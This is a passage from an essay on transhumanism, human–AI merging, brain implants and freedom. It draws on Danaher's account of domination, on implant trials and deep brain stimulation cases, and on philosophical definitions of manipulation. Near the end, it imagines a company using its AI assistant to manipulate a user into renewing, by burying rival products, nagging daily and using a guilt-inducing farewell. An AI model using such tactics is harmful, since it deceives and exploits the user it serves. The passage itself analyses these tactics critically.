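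According to Plunkett (2024), a key part of Heidegger's complaint is that this outlook leaves people unable to understand nature as anything but a resource. That is hard to believe. A hospital manager can count patients as demand for beds in the morning and still see her dying father as her father when she sits with him in the afternoon. Heidegger could reply that he was describing a danger that had not yet been fully realized, and he did hope that art might preserve other ways of seeing. But in that case the technological outlook is one among several, and critics have to show where it displaces the others.

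In *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026), the International Theological Commission, a group of Catholic theologians who advise the Vatican, takes up Pope Francis's criticism of a "technocratic paradigm", in which people treat reality as formless and "entirely available for manipulation". The commission extends this criticism to the treatment of people. It argues that in a world full of AI, human action becomes "material to be analysed and shaped according to power or market objectives", and that these objectives are not always visible.

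One reason to think that people become material to be shaped is that they adapt their lives to their tools, as they do when a motorway lets them work further from home. Digital tools affect them more intimately, by changing what they think and how they think it. The companies behind some systems have not disclosed their algorithms to any public authority, and automated systems help to decide who gets medical care or a loan, and how likely a prisoner is to reoffend. This argument is more persuasive than Heidegger's account because an investigator could check it, for example by finding out whether a lender explains its refusals. It also returns the emphasis to people who have power over others.

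### Profit and ownership

Secular critics say more about who those people are. Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, writes about "surveillance capitalism", the business of recording what people do and profiting from predictions of what they will do next. A company that sells these predictions can also gain by steering people to do what it predicted. In *Caveat Usor*, Zuboff treats this as inequality in knowledge and begins with the question "who knows?" Her opening example is from 2011, when Spain's data protection agency took up the claims of ninety citizens to a "right to be forgotten".

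Zuboff doesn't think technology made surveillance capitalism inevitable. *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action* (2019) calls it "an economic creation" that democracies can debate, restrain or even outlaw. In *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy?* (2022), she says it arose when American democracy "stood down". On this view, the trouble with the businesswoman's implant would be how the company makes money.

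The premise about profit is therefore true of some businesses and not of others. A company funded by subscriptions also wants to keep its customers, but it may do so by serving them well. The controllers on Earth in Clynes and Kline's proposal aimed to keep the crew alive. Good motives would not remove the whole problem, because a company that could alter the woman's moods whenever it liked would dominate her even if it never did so.

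Thomas (2024), in *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, blames the wider economy more than any one kind of company. Max More and Natasha Vita-More wrote that transhumanism needs inclusivity, plurality and continuous questioning of knowledge. Thomas argues that competition between companies and between states would defeat all three. Companies would record the world and rebuild it to make it easier to record and predict, which Thomas calls Data Totalitarianism. People would be free to choose their enhancements but would have to choose the ones that kept them competitive. Thomas calls this Transcendent Conformity: "We literally have to transcend in order to conform". Automation could also leave many people without work, and the powerful might come to regard them as worthless, which Thomas calls Systemic Dehumanization.

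The argument about conformity is the most convincing because it doesn't require anyone to intend harm. The businesswoman might prefer an implant that made her a better listener, but buy one that made her faster at invoicing because her competitors had bought it. Thomas also draws on the philosopher Byung-Chul Han, who thinks that people now regard themselves as projects and drive themselves to achieve. Such a person is both the designer and the material, which doesn't fit the premise that some people use the technology on others. The argument about dehumanisation is more speculative. Thomas suggests that dehumanisation could end in genocide, but that would require mass unemployment, widely available and very powerful weapons, and rulers who did not care.

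Thomas also concedes that total control is impossible because the technologies create new complexity and many rivals use them at once to gain influence. This weakens the shared argument, since companies may treat people as material and still fail to shape them as intended. A clumsy attempt can do harm, but it doesn't turn people into Lewis's artefacts.

Altman has said that he would love to upload his brain to the cloud. In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, Émile Torres (2026) asks who will own the computers on which digital minds exist. The owner of the hardware could presumably pause, copy or edit anyone who lived on it, which may be the extreme case of what the critics fear. Torres is more concerned that billionaires would keep the rest of humanity out, and cites their gated communities, their bunkers and their wish to leave for Mars. Zuboff, by contrast, worries about the people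 whom technology companies take in. The evidence for exclusion is thin, since owning a bunker is a poor guide to what someone's company would sell, and AI companies have so far wanted as many customers as they could get.

Torres also objects to the aim itself. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025) uses the phrase "digital eugenics" for plans to do away with biology, either by uploading people or by building AI systems to succeed them. Torres mentions a 2025 symposium in a San Francisco mansion called "Worthy Successor: AI and the Future After Humankind". Torres argues that earlier eugenicists wanted some groups of humans to dominate others, whereas transhumanists want a new species to take over. The comparison is fair to a plan for replacing humanity, since most people would never have agreed to it, but less fair to voluntary uploading, since people who upload themselves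 don't force anyone else to do the same. Torres shares Schneider's doubt about whether anyone would survive uploading, and quotes the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who calls it a sophisticated form of suicide.

Imagining different owners helps separate objections to enhancement from objections to its owners. If the people who used the implant also owned the company, published its code and voted on every update, Zuboff would have little left to object to. Thomas rejects the idea of a fixed human nature, so does not object to changing people as such, but would still object if competition forced everyone to buy the implant. The arrangement would answer Torres's question about who owned the machines, but Torres would still oppose a successor species. Lewis would point out that the majority could outvote a minority and make choices for their children. Heidegger would see people voting to treat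 their own minds as stock. The theologians would still ask what purpose the implant served.

### The value of human limits

The purpose of AI is a central concern of Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), a formal letter on Church teaching. He signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII wrote about industry and the condition of workers (Vatican, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). The date was apt, since Leo XIV has compared the arrival of AI to another industrial revolution.

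The encyclical describes AI as "a valuable tool that requires vigilance" and calls for people to govern it responsibly and transparently. It treats transhumanism and posthumanism as narratives that underlie the technology. It sets human limits, the heart and the "grandeur of the human person" against these narratives, and finds the authentic "more than human" in grace, God's freely given help.

The International Theological Commission argues at greater length that each life is a gift that comes before anything a person makes of it. In its view, people who dream of creating themselves forget this and come to see the world as raw fact for the powerful to exploit. The commission calls the transhumanist hope of immortality through technology "both naive and arrogant". But it also follows Pope Benedict XVI in regarding technological progress as a response to a calling from God, quotes Pope Francis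 on the beauty of aircraft and skyscrapers, and credits digital media with helping people take part in politics. It says that the desire to surpass oneself belongs to human nature and that people should not resign themselves to every limitation, but it rejects a surpassing that would replace or suppress the human.

A reader without this faith will find the argument hard to use. The commission agrees that people need not accept every limit, so it has to say which ones are worth keeping, and its answer depends on God's purposes for human beings. Without those purposes, it is hard to say why people should cure dementia but accept ageing. Under Bostrom and Ord's reversal test, a critic who values these limits would also have to explain why tighter ones would not be better still. Only a believer can answer that the value lies in accepting what God gives, whatever the amount.

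Lewis's remark about obstinate children suggests a reason to preserve some human limits that doesn't depend on religious faith. If nobody can reshape human nature at will, people are protected from anyone who would like to, and they might want to keep that protection for the same reason that they keep locks on their doors. This argument would persuade many secular readers, but it defends only the limits that make minds hard for other people to rewrite. It gives nobody a reason to stay forgetful or tired, since tired people are easier to manipulate.

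### Change chosen and change imposed

Transhumanists reply that the critics confuse changing oneself with being changed by somebody else. Sandberg, who defends the right to alter one's own body, accepts Kant's principle that human beings are ends in themselves, but says in a passage Thomas quotes that the principle doesn't rule out "the use of oneself as a tool to achieve oneself". Sandberg thinks the freedom to change and grow is one of the best protections against being used by others.

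Jordan explains how such a change might go well, using the example of a man who likes chocolate but wishes he didn't. The man's motives already conflict, and his friends and the shops already influence them. If he could edit the desire, he could first find out why he has it, what part it has played in his life and what would follow from losing it. A decision this well informed would not be a whim, nor would it require Lewis's Tao. Jordan adds that people could use the same technology to become more benevolent. Since Lewis thought benevolence essential to being human, they would become more human by his standard.

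Lewis's lectures leave some room for this. He allowed that people who live by a moral tradition can develop it from within, as a great poet changes the language he loves. Suppose a woman took a drug to become more patient with her sister because she believed she owed her patience. She would be acting on the tradition, and it is hard to see who would be conditioning her. Lewis might answer that she had begun to treat patience as a level to adjust, but that is a much milder complaint than the abolition of man.

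The reply is less successful when somebody else supplies the technology. Jordan deliberately leaves the Conditioners out of his essay. He offers only the hope that people who understood their wish to dominate others as a leftover from evolution would feel it less. But people who profit from dominating others have little reason to examine that wish. Jordan also concedes that everything depends on a person's state of mind when she makes the first change. An AI assistant may already have shaped that state of mind.

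Thomas gives Sandberg a more sweeping answer, arguing that nobody's brain is free of influence because other people, tools and the economy help make each person who she is. A right against force, which Thomas calls "an 18th-century solution to a 21st-century condition", therefore protects people from very little. This is a good criticism of Sandberg, but it may also make manipulation harder to criticise. If outside influences make people who they are, the company that adjusts the woman's wishes is doing what her mother once did, and a critic has to explain why the company is worse. Thomas borrows an answer from the German philosopher Theodor Adorno, who held that people can recognise what is inhuman without agreeing on what a human being should be. This works for cruelty, but it doesn't help much with an assistant that leaves its user slightly less sure of herself each week.

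Transhumanists can also say that people who could abuse a power won't necessarily do so. Anaesthetists make patients helpless every day, and very few take advantage of it. Colleagues watch them, the law would punish abuse, and patients have good reason to trust these safeguards. The critics overlook such safeguards when they infer what will happen to everyone else from the fact that some people hold a power. Lewis would rightly say that the anaesthetist still has power over the patient, but most people accept that kind of power when they can hold the person who has it accountable.

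The effects of the implant may be harder for a patient to notice than a surgical mistake, which supports the critics. A patient who wakes up with a bandage on the wrong leg knows that something has gone wrong, but a woman whose wishes a company has altered may wake up content and find nothing to complain about.

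## The view that merging exchanges one kind of dependence for another

John Danaher, a legal philosopher at the University of Galway, used the idea that a person can have nothing to complain about and still be unfree to develop a position between the transhumanists and their critics. He presented it in a keynote lecture in Tübingen, Germany, on 13 July 2017, and posted the text on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions. His university lists the lecture as Danaher (2017), in *Transhumanism, Scientization and Algorithms*.

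Danaher starts from O'Connell's suggestion that emancipation from biology would really be enslavement to technology. He denies that this is a paradox and thinks people should ask whether exchanging one kind of unfreedom for another is worthwhile.

### Freedom from interference and from domination

Philosophers sometimes use "freedom" for the power to make choices that nothing outside the person determines. Danaher suspects that only people who believe in a non-natural soul can make sense of this. Political freedom is more modest, and people have it when they can choose according to their own preferences without other people getting in the way. Danaher uses two old thought experiments to show that "getting in the way" can mean different things.

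On the theory of freedom as non-interference, people are free as long as nobody interferes with their choices. Suppose a highwayman points a pistol at a stagecoach passenger and demands his money or his life. The passenger chooses to hand over the money, but not freely, because the robber has interfered with his choice.

A slave might have a kind master who happens to want exactly what the slave would have done anyway. The master never interferes, so on the same theory the slave is free, which is absurd. On the theory of freedom as non-domination, he is unfree because his master could interfere at any time, so he depends on the master's good will and has to avoid losing it.

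The philosopher Philip Pettit, who did much to revive this theory, holds that someone with power over people dominates them when they have no control over how it is used. An anaesthetist who answers to colleagues and courts therefore does not dominate her patients. The company behind the businesswoman's implant would dominate her if it could alter her assistant overnight and she could do nothing about it, even if its owners were kind.

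Transhumanists want a further kind of freedom, which Danaher calls biological freedom. People have it when the limits of the human body don't restrict how they can live. In *Enhancement*, Danaher gives some everyday examples of these limits. People perceive only a narrow range of light and sound, and they can handle only a few variables at once. Pearce's three "supers" address larger limits.

Danaher presents transhumanism as a continuation of the Enlightenment, whose thinkers fought the limits that people impose on one another. He imagines transhumanists reasoning that humanity has "got the basic hang of political freedom" and can now turn to biology. Zuboff and Thomas would dispute that. If companies already have unchecked power over people, it matters which freedom comes first, because the same companies will supply much of the technology for biological freedom.

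### How technology can make people less free

Danaher describes three ways this can happen. One is technological coercion, in which a benefit comes with conditions. A social network may be free only to people who share personal information and accept advertising, and an insurer may charge less to customers who wear a health monitor. Danaher uses "coercion" loosely here, because someone who turns down a discount is no worse off than before, unlike someone who refuses an armed robber's demand. The word fits better if every insurer adopts the scheme and the ordinary price rises so much that someone who refuses the monitor can't afford insurance.

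Technological domination requires no special conditions. Phones record where people go and what they do, and whoever holds the records could use them against anyone who disobeys. Sebastian Thrun, who co-founded Google's research laboratory X, has imagined constant monitoring that would catch illnesses early. A pessimist would answer that these patients would live like the happy slave, who is content but still under a master's power.

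People become dependent on technology when they let machines choose for them or become helpless without the machines. Drivers have got into trouble by following satellite navigation when they could see that it was wrong. Most devices are also networked, so people who rely on them are exposed to anyone who can hack them. Danaher thinks dependency may be the most serious of the three.

People can be dependent without having a master, and they may even be dominated by technology without one. Danaher cites writers who call technological domination "functionally agentless" because the power doesn't come from any single person or institution. This strains the comparison with slavery, because if a hundred companies and automated systems each have a little influence over the businesswoman, there is nobody whose good will she could try to keep. But she would also have no way to contest what they did,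 and on Pettit's account that lack of control is the main objection to domination.

### Where a device is and what it does

According to Danaher, a technology's danger to freedom depends partly on whether it is outside or inside the body, and partly on whether it complements human abilities or competes with them. He takes the second distinction from the complexity theorist David Krakauer. Using an abacus makes people better at arithmetic, whereas leaving sums to a computer does not. Both distinctions are matters of degree, but together they make a table with four boxes. Danaher himself places cochlear implants in it, and the other entries apply his criteria to other devices.

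| | Complements the user's abilities | Replaces the user's abilities |
|---|---|---|
| **Outside the body** | An AI assistant that questions its user's reasoning | A navigation app; an AI assistant that drafts and decides |
| **Inside the body** | A cochlear implant | A brain implant that acts without the user's input |

A cochlear implant turns sound into electrical pulses that stimulate the auditory nerve. Its user still listens and decides what to make of what she hears, so the implant extends an ability without taking over a decision. But she can't easily give it up, because removing it requires surgery and the original operation may have destroyed her remaining natural hearing.

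A navigation app is much easier to remove, since a driver can delete it in a few seconds, but he may then find that he no longer knows his way around. People may therefore find it hard to stop depending on a tool that is easy to remove.

The AI assistant fits in either column, and the businesswoman may move it from one to the other without noticing. For example, on Monday it might question her reasons for wanting to hire someone, and by Friday it might be choosing the candidate. An implant would also move it down the grid, because she could no longer close the laptop and think without it.

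Danaher worries most about devices that are inside the body and take over from it, because users can't easily detach themselves and the device may change what they do without their direct input. Yet some people with epilepsy already have an implant that detects the start of a seizure and delivers a pulse to stop it. They would hardly want to be consulted each time, because nobody regards the onset of a seizure as her own decision. An implant that suppressed anger in the same way would belong to the same category, but it would be far more troubling, because people often have reasons to be angry.

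The grid therefore leaves out both what the device takes over and who controls it. It puts a seizure implant that only the patient's doctor can adjust in the same box as one that its manufacturer can adjust at will, although only the manufacturer's power looks like domination. Danaher's account of domination captures this difference, so the grid works best alongside it.

### Danaher's four replies

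His first reply to the supposed paradox is that transhumanism doesn't require people to trade a biological prison for a technological one. Transhumanists should prefer devices that work with the body from inside it, because they want to extend human abilities while keeping the person who has them. But AI and robotics, which compete with human abilities, have advanced faster than technologies that complement them. This was true in 2017 and is more obvious now.

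He then argues that perfect freedom is neither possible nor desirable. Anyone who acts in the world is subject to causes in it. Choices also matter to people partly because they can't undo all of them. Someone who could undo every decision would have no reason to take any of them seriously.

People therefore have to compare mixtures of freedom and constraint. Danaher does this using three conditions of autonomy from the philosopher Joseph Raz. The first is rationality, the ability to act for reasons in pursuit of goals. The second is having a range of valuable options, and the third is independence, which means freedom from interference and domination. Danaher treats these as three dimensions along which every life can be placed. Nobody can have the maximum of all three. A man who refuses all help becomes more independent, but he has fewer options, and he may pursue his goals less sensibly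 because he takes no advice. People also give up some freedom now to have more later, for example by having part of their pay go automatically into a pension.

In his last, more personal reply, Danaher says he shares most of the transhumanists' aims and many of the pessimists' fears, and he recommends that people become "cautiously optimistic technological sceptics" who choose carefully among new devices.

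### Whether calling it a trade-off answers the critic

These replies answer O'Connell's claim that the enslavement would be "total". They also answer anyone who rejects an implant merely because its user would depend on it, since she already depends on her liver and the electricity grid. But a critic can accept these replies and still reject the implant. Danaher's transhumanist thinks the loss of privacy is a small sacrifice for a longer and happier life, while his pessimist would rather grow old and die than live under constant surveillance. Raz's conditions help identify where the two disagree, but they don't determine how much independence is worth giving up for a better memory.

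People may not even be able to trade these conditions so freely. Raz presented them as requirements for an autonomous life, which suggests that a person needs enough of each. A slave whose master pays for an operation to restore his sight gains a great deal, but he is no less a slave. If an autonomous life requires a minimum of independence, people can trade away only what they have above it, and the critic can say that an implant under a company's control takes them below it.

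Another difficulty is that a technological master can respond to a person's resistance, while a biological limit cannot. A company can learn what a customer will tolerate and change its terms when she finds a way round them. Arthritis doesn't adjust to the treatments she can afford, even if it restricts her as much today as the company does. Danaher's framework can account for this difference because domination concerns what someone could do, but a simple tally of present benefits and burdens would leave it out.

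*Transcendent Conformity* criticises transhumanists for imagining an individual who has every possibility technology offers and none of the limits society imposes. The same criticism applies to anyone who judges the exchange by its effect on one person at a time. If the businesswoman's competitors all accept implants, she loses an option before she decides whether to accept one herself.

So "everything is a trade-off" partly answers the original question and partly restates it in a more useful form, because people can investigate particular trade-offs. They can find out what an implant gives its user, what it can change in her, and what happens to her if the maker loses interest.

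### How implants read and write

Neurons communicate through brief electrical pulses, which a reading device detects with nearby electrodes. In the most common arrangement, a surgeon places the electrodes in or near the motor cortex, the part of the brain that plans movement, and the patient imagines moving a hand. Software records the activity that goes with each imagined movement until it can predict the movement from the activity alone. It can then move a cursor right when the patient tries to move right. This works even when the patient is paralysed, because they can still intend to move.

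Where a brain implant sits affects how much it can pick up. Neuralink's N1 sits in the skull, and a robot threads its flexible electrodes into the brain. Synchron, a rival company, avoids opening the skull. According to Tech Times' *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI* (2026), a doctor passes a mesh tube called the Stentrode through a blood vessel until it lodges in a vein beside the motor cortex. This operation is safer, but the Stentrode gets a coarser signal because it has 16 electrodes, compared with the N1's 1,024.

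Decoding speech requires more guesswork. The software typically estimates which speech sounds the patient is trying to make, and a language model predicts which words those sounds probably form. The patient's sentence is therefore partly a prediction, like text typed with autocorrect. A badly designed reading device could change what other people hear her say, though it wouldn't change what she wants.

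A writing device sends current the other way, in pulses from an electrode that change the voltage around nearby neurons and make them more or less likely to fire. Neuralink's planned vision implant, Blindsight, is an example. According to *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon* (zhangguanghua, 2026), a camera captures a scene, software converts it into pulses, and the implant delivers them to the visual cortex. The user sees spots of light, called phosphenes, without using the eyes or optic nerves.

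Some implants can both stimulate the brain and read signals from it. A stroke patient with an implant from the German company Cortec was receiving stimulation to help him recover movement, and he then used the same electrodes to control a computer. Cortec's chief executive, quoted in Alexander's *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead*, believes this is the first case of its kind.

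### What implants could do by late 2026

Neuralink announced on 25 November 2026 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to begin a pivotal trial of its brain implant in patients with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). The FDA has not approved the implant itself, and a company needs a pivotal trial before it can ask to sell a device. According to Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, more than 30 people have taken part in Neuralink's studies so far, and the company has not announced how many the new trial will include.

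The first of those people was Noland Arbaugh, who was paralysed from the neck down after an accident at a lake. Before his operation on 28 January 2024, he used a computer by tapping the screen with a stick in his mouth. Ashlee Vance's cover story for *LIFE* magazine describes how much he wanted to play video games again and how he liked the idea of becoming a cyborg. The implant let him move a cursor by intending to, but a few weeks later many of its threads slipped out of place and he lost much of that control. He now depended on Neuralink's engineers for the ability he had regained, and they restored it by changing the software to make better use of the remaining signals.

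In July 2026 Neuralink showed a participant driving an electric wheelchair and adjusting its seat by thought, and it is also testing control of a robotic arm, *420亿估值背后* (钛媒体, 2026) reports. In September it released a video of Terry, a man with ALS whose implant turns the words he thinks into speech. *ALS Patient Speaks Again After Neuralink Turns His Thoughts Into Spoken Words* (Quintet, 2026) identifies him as the third participant in that trial. The company has also trained an AI model on 50,000 hours of brain signals. *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей* (Jin, 2026) reports that this made calibration several times faster and let users move a cursor faster than healthy people do.

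Synchron tested the Stentrode in ten people in early trials in Australia and the United States. One of them, Mark Jackson, used it in 2025 to open apps and write messages on an iPad without moving or speaking. The implant treats a decoded thought much like a key press, so the user has a small set of commands and cannot send whole ideas to the machine. Synchron raised $200 million in November 2025 for a pivotal trial that it planned to begin in 2026.

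The best results for speech come from the University of California, Davis. Casey Harrell, who has ALS, has used its implant every day for two years without researchers present. Constantin (2026) reports in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* that he works full time. Paradromics announced in September 2026 that its first participant, a woman with motor neuron disease, had talked to her grandchildren by phone in words she chose herself. In October the FDA let Paradromics consider volunteers from anywhere in the country, not only those living within four hours' drive of a clinic.

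Some devices last for years. *Performance of intracortical microelectrode arrays in people with implanted brain–computer interfaces* (Hahn, 2026) reports on an older type of electrode implanted in 14 people. Most of the implants kept detecting intended movements, some for as long as 7.3 years. The evidence on safety is weaker. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) reports that studies are small, sometimes count the same patients twice, and follow them up incompletely. It also counts the loss of functions that participants have come to depend on as a harm.

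None of these trials offers the businesswoman what she was promised. They help people who can't move or speak to do things she already does with her hands and voice. For an assistant's replies to reach her almost as thoughts, a device would have to write meanings into her brain, but Blindsight is meant only to produce spots of light. On 3 December 2026 Musk was still describing the first operation to implant Blindsight in a person as imminent.

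Companies that want to reach healthy customers have a reason to avoid surgery. Merge Labs, Altman's company, hopes to use ultrasound and molecules instead of electrodes, but it does not appear to have tested a device in patients. *'The pieces are finally in place'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Bridge Neurotech, a start-up that also wants to read the brain with ultrasound, raised $13.5 million in October 2026. A device that needs no surgery would be a real improvement in Danaher's terms, because people could take it off. It would also remove the operation that now makes most healthy people hesitate.

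### Stimulation and the self

Writing to the brain is far more common than reading from it. Well over 100,000 people have had deep brain stimulation, mostly for Parkinson's disease. A surgeon places a thin lead deep in the brain, and a battery in the chest sends it more than a hundred pulses a second. Doctors can change the settings from outside the body. Many patients tremble less, move more easily, and need less medication.

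In a 2006 study, the Swiss neurologist Michael Schüpbach and colleagues interviewed 29 Parkinson's patients in Paris before and after surgery for deep brain stimulation. The patients' movement had improved, but many felt like strangers to themselves, and some had lost interest in their work or fallen out with their partners. In a 2015 study from Cologne, Lewis, Maier and colleagues found that about a fifth of patients noticed a change in their personality, compared with more than two-fifths of their carers. This difference is a problem for anyone who would rely on users to report how an implant has changed them.

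A Dutch case from 2004 shows how stark the exchange can be. Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a man with Parkinson's disease who became manic and ran up large debts when his stimulator was on, but was rational and bedridden when it was off. No setting left him both rational and able to move around. His doctors turned the stimulator off, judged him competent to decide, and asked him what he wanted. He chose to have it on and to live in a psychiatric hospital.

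The patient knowingly gave up some rationality, in Raz's sense, for more options. His doctors let him make that choice in a state of mind that the device had not produced. The businesswoman would not have that chance if the implant altered her gradually and she never turned it off.

Mariska Mantione and colleagues reported a stranger case in 2014. A man receiving brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder developed a passion for the singer Johnny Cash, whose music had never interested him. When the batteries ran down, he went back to his old favourites. This is an unusually clear example of a preference shift, because the new taste came and went with the current. Nobody had intended the change or could have used the same settings to make another patient love Johnny Cash.

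Frédéric Gilbert and colleagues think that ethicists have made too much of such stories. They searched more than 1,500 articles for evidence that deep brain stimulation changes personality, identity or autonomy, and found many discussions of the danger but very few first-hand studies of patients. Much of the evidence came from single cases. It is also hard to isolate the effect of the stimulation. Parkinson's disease can itself change a person's character, the drugs for it can make people gamble, and patients whose doctors reduce those drugs after surgery may become apathetic. A man who leaves his wife once he can walk again may simply have wanted to leave for a long time.

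The criticism is fair about how often these changes happen. It doesn't undermine the cases in which a change appeared when the stimulator was on and disappeared when it was off, because neither the disease nor the patient's new circumstances could easily explain that pattern. Stimulation can alter moods, impulses and even tastes, but doctors can't install a desire of their choosing, so C. S. Lewis's irresistible technique is still a long way off.

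### What happens when the maker fails

Dependence on the maker has already harmed people. Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, joined a trial of a brain implant made by the American company NeuroVista. Electrodes on the surface of her brain recorded its activity, and lights on a handheld unit showed how likely a seizure was. If the risk was high, she could take medication or stay at home. The implant only recorded her brain activity, but she came to feel that it was part of her and that she had become a new and more confident person.

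NeuroVista ran out of money in 2013, and the participants had to have their implants removed. Leggett and her husband tried to buy hers and were willing to take out another mortgage on their house, but they failed. Gilbert, who is sceptical about much of the evidence on stimulation, interviewed her with colleagues and published her account in 2023. Leggett said she had lost part of herself, and she grieved for it long afterwards.

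Her case fits Danaher's analysis well. The implant improved Leggett's rationality by letting her plan around her seizures, and it gave her options that other people take for granted. It also made her less independent, because a company could take these benefits away. No one manipulated her, and the company did not want to harm her. A right to remove the implant would not have helped, because she needed a right to keep it.

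Owners of the Argus II retinal implant did keep their devices. Second Sight, a Californian company, sold the implant to people who had gone blind from a disease of the retina. A camera on a pair of glasses sent images to 60 electrodes in the eye, which produced flashes and rough shapes. More than 350 people received one. The company gave up on the product in 2019 and nearly went bankrupt the following year. In 2022 the journalists Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in *IEEE Spectrum* that customers could expect no more repairs or upgrades, and that some relied on one another for spare parts. One man whose doctor wanted to scan his brain had trouble finding anyone at the company who could advise him about the implant.

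These people still owned their devices in the ordinary sense. But an implant that needs its maker's parts and expertise never fully belongs to its user, and a contract that let a patient keep it would be worth little once the engineers had gone. This dependence also differs from dependence on biology, because a retina fails from a disease that doctors can study, whereas Argus II users lost their support because a business plan failed.

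### What reading permits and what writing permits

A company that controls a reading device can learn a limited amount about its user. Electrodes in the motor cortex record attempts to move or speak, and reveal little about her political opinions or her feelings for her sister. But those signals could still be valuable if the company combined them with a record of what was on the screen. It might learn, for instance, that she started reaching to buy something and then stopped. To influence her, the company would still have to show or tell her something, as any website does, and she could judge what she saw or heard.

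A company that controls a writing device can influence her in a way that bypasses her judgement. Nobody offered the man in Mantione's study a reason to like Johnny Cash, so he had nothing to assess or reject. At present this power is crude, its effects vary from one patient to the next, and doctors use it to treat serious illness. The businesswoman has less to fear from it than from an assistant, which can already tailor its words to her particular hopes and worries.

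The distinction between reading from the brain and writing to it will matter less as devices do both. Such a device could stimulate the brain, observe the result and adjust the next pulse. A seizure implant works this way, and Clynes and Kline proposed the same method for controlling an astronaut's blood pressure. If a device controlled mood like this, someone would have to decide which mood to aim for. A patient who chose the target herself and could change it later would have a new way to govern her own life. If the manufacturer chose it, she might feel perfectly well and still be in the position of the happy slave.

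## When influence becomes manipulation

An electrode can change a man's taste in music without giving him any reasons to judge. An AI assistant has to influence people through words, lists and timing, which people also use to influence one another every day. Philosophers have been trying since the 1970s to say which of these influences are manipulative. Manipulation can't be defined simply as influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion, because a friendly smile also fits that description and is seldom manipulative.

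Suppose the businesswoman's subscription to her assistant is about to run out. The company could use the assistant in five ways to get her to renew:

- Accurate comparison: the assistant sets out what it and its rivals cost, without errors or omissions.
- Sad farewell: it tells her that if she leaves, it will lose everything it knows about her. This is true, because the company deletes the records and won't let customers take them elsewhere. But she could rebuild the useful part in an afternoon, and the company chose the wording to make customers feel worse than the loss deserves.
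- Buried rivals: when she asks about alternatives, it puts the best ones low on the list and doesn't tell her.
- Daily requests: it asks her every day whether she would like to renew.
- Helpful framing: renewing really is best for her, and the assistant describes the true facts as things she would lose by leaving, because people respond more strongly to losses than to gains.

The company wants her to choose well when it uses the helpful framing, but in the other four cases it only wants her fee. Its staff choose every tactic deliberately, so the verdicts do not depend on whether a machine can intend to manipulate someone.

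### Getting round a person's reason

The most popular idea is that a manipulator bypasses the target's reason. This fits subliminal advertising, at least as people imagine it. If a message flashed too quickly to notice could make someone buy a Coke, the advertiser would clearly have manipulated her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) adds that such methods are almost certainly much less effective than their reputation suggests.

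It is unclear how literally to take "bypass". A strict reading would exclude most of what people call manipulation, including guilt trips, which give their targets plenty to think about. A loose reading would count any influence that isn't a reason, which is far too broad. In *An Elusive Concept*, the philosopher Shlomo Cohen (2025) gives the examples of smiling at a clerk and dressing smartly for a job interview. He also points out that "Go on, do as you said!" can be an order, a plea or a sneer, depending on the speaker's tone. Since tone isn't a reason, the loose reading would make nearly all talk manipulation.

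Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence, meaning influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition fits the case of the buried rivals well, since the businesswoman sees only a list. But it excludes nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips, which are hard to miss. Some philosophers reply that the manipulator only needs to hide his intention, but a teenager who nags her parents for a new phone doesn't hide her intention either.

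Other philosophers say that a manipulator interferes with the way people respond to reasons. Moti Gorin illustrates this with a man called Jacques, who believes in God and is also convinced that life without God would not be worth living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, finds the best arguments for atheism and presents them to him. Jacques thinks them over carefully, accepts them and kills himself. James has hidden no argument and subverted no reasoning, yet he has plainly manipulated Jacques. Gorin concludes that manipulation "deliberately fails to track reasons". On his definition, one person manipulates another by deliberately influencing her to do something, without coercion, if any of these is true:

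1. He believes she lacks sufficient reason to do it.
2. He believes she has sufficient reason, but that is not what motivates him.
3. Her reason does motivate him, but he leads her to act for some other reason.
4. He uses means that do not reliably track reasons, such as background music or the way he frames a choice.

James meets at least the second condition. Unfortunately, this standard would also make most honest shopkeepers manipulators. A company meets the second condition if it gives the businesswoman an accurate comparison and believes renewing is worth her while, but cares only about her fee. If it believes renewing is a bad deal for her, it meets the first condition instead.

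Cohen tests Gorin's definition with an example about a party. David hopes that Dina will come, because she would probably bring a friend he fancies. In one version, Dina asks him whether she should go, and he truthfully tells her that she would meet useful people there. Cohen doesn't consider this manipulative. In the other version, Dina is in love with David, and he seeks her out to give her the same advice. This does seem manipulative, although his words and motive are the same. The definition can't explain why the motive matters in one version and not in the other. Cohen also objects to the fourth condition, because a pat on a discouraged colleague's shoulder doesn't track reasons either.

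Massimo Renzo's account avoids some of this. He thinks a manipulator intentionally interferes with a person's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she does the wrong thing, or the right thing for the wrong reason. On his view, manipulators need their victims to reason rather than bypassing their reason. The company, for example, needs the businesswoman to study its rigged list and sensibly pick something near the top. Renzo's account is less helpful when it is unclear which reasons count. If she stays with an expensive assistant out of loyalty, she is acting on a reason of her own, but her accountant would say she was ignoring a better one.

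### Leading people astray

In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), the philosopher Robert Noggle compared manipulation to operating a machine with three levers: belief, desire and emotion. He held that manipulating someone means trying to move a lever away from its ideal setting. In his account, beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what a person thinks she has most reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it.

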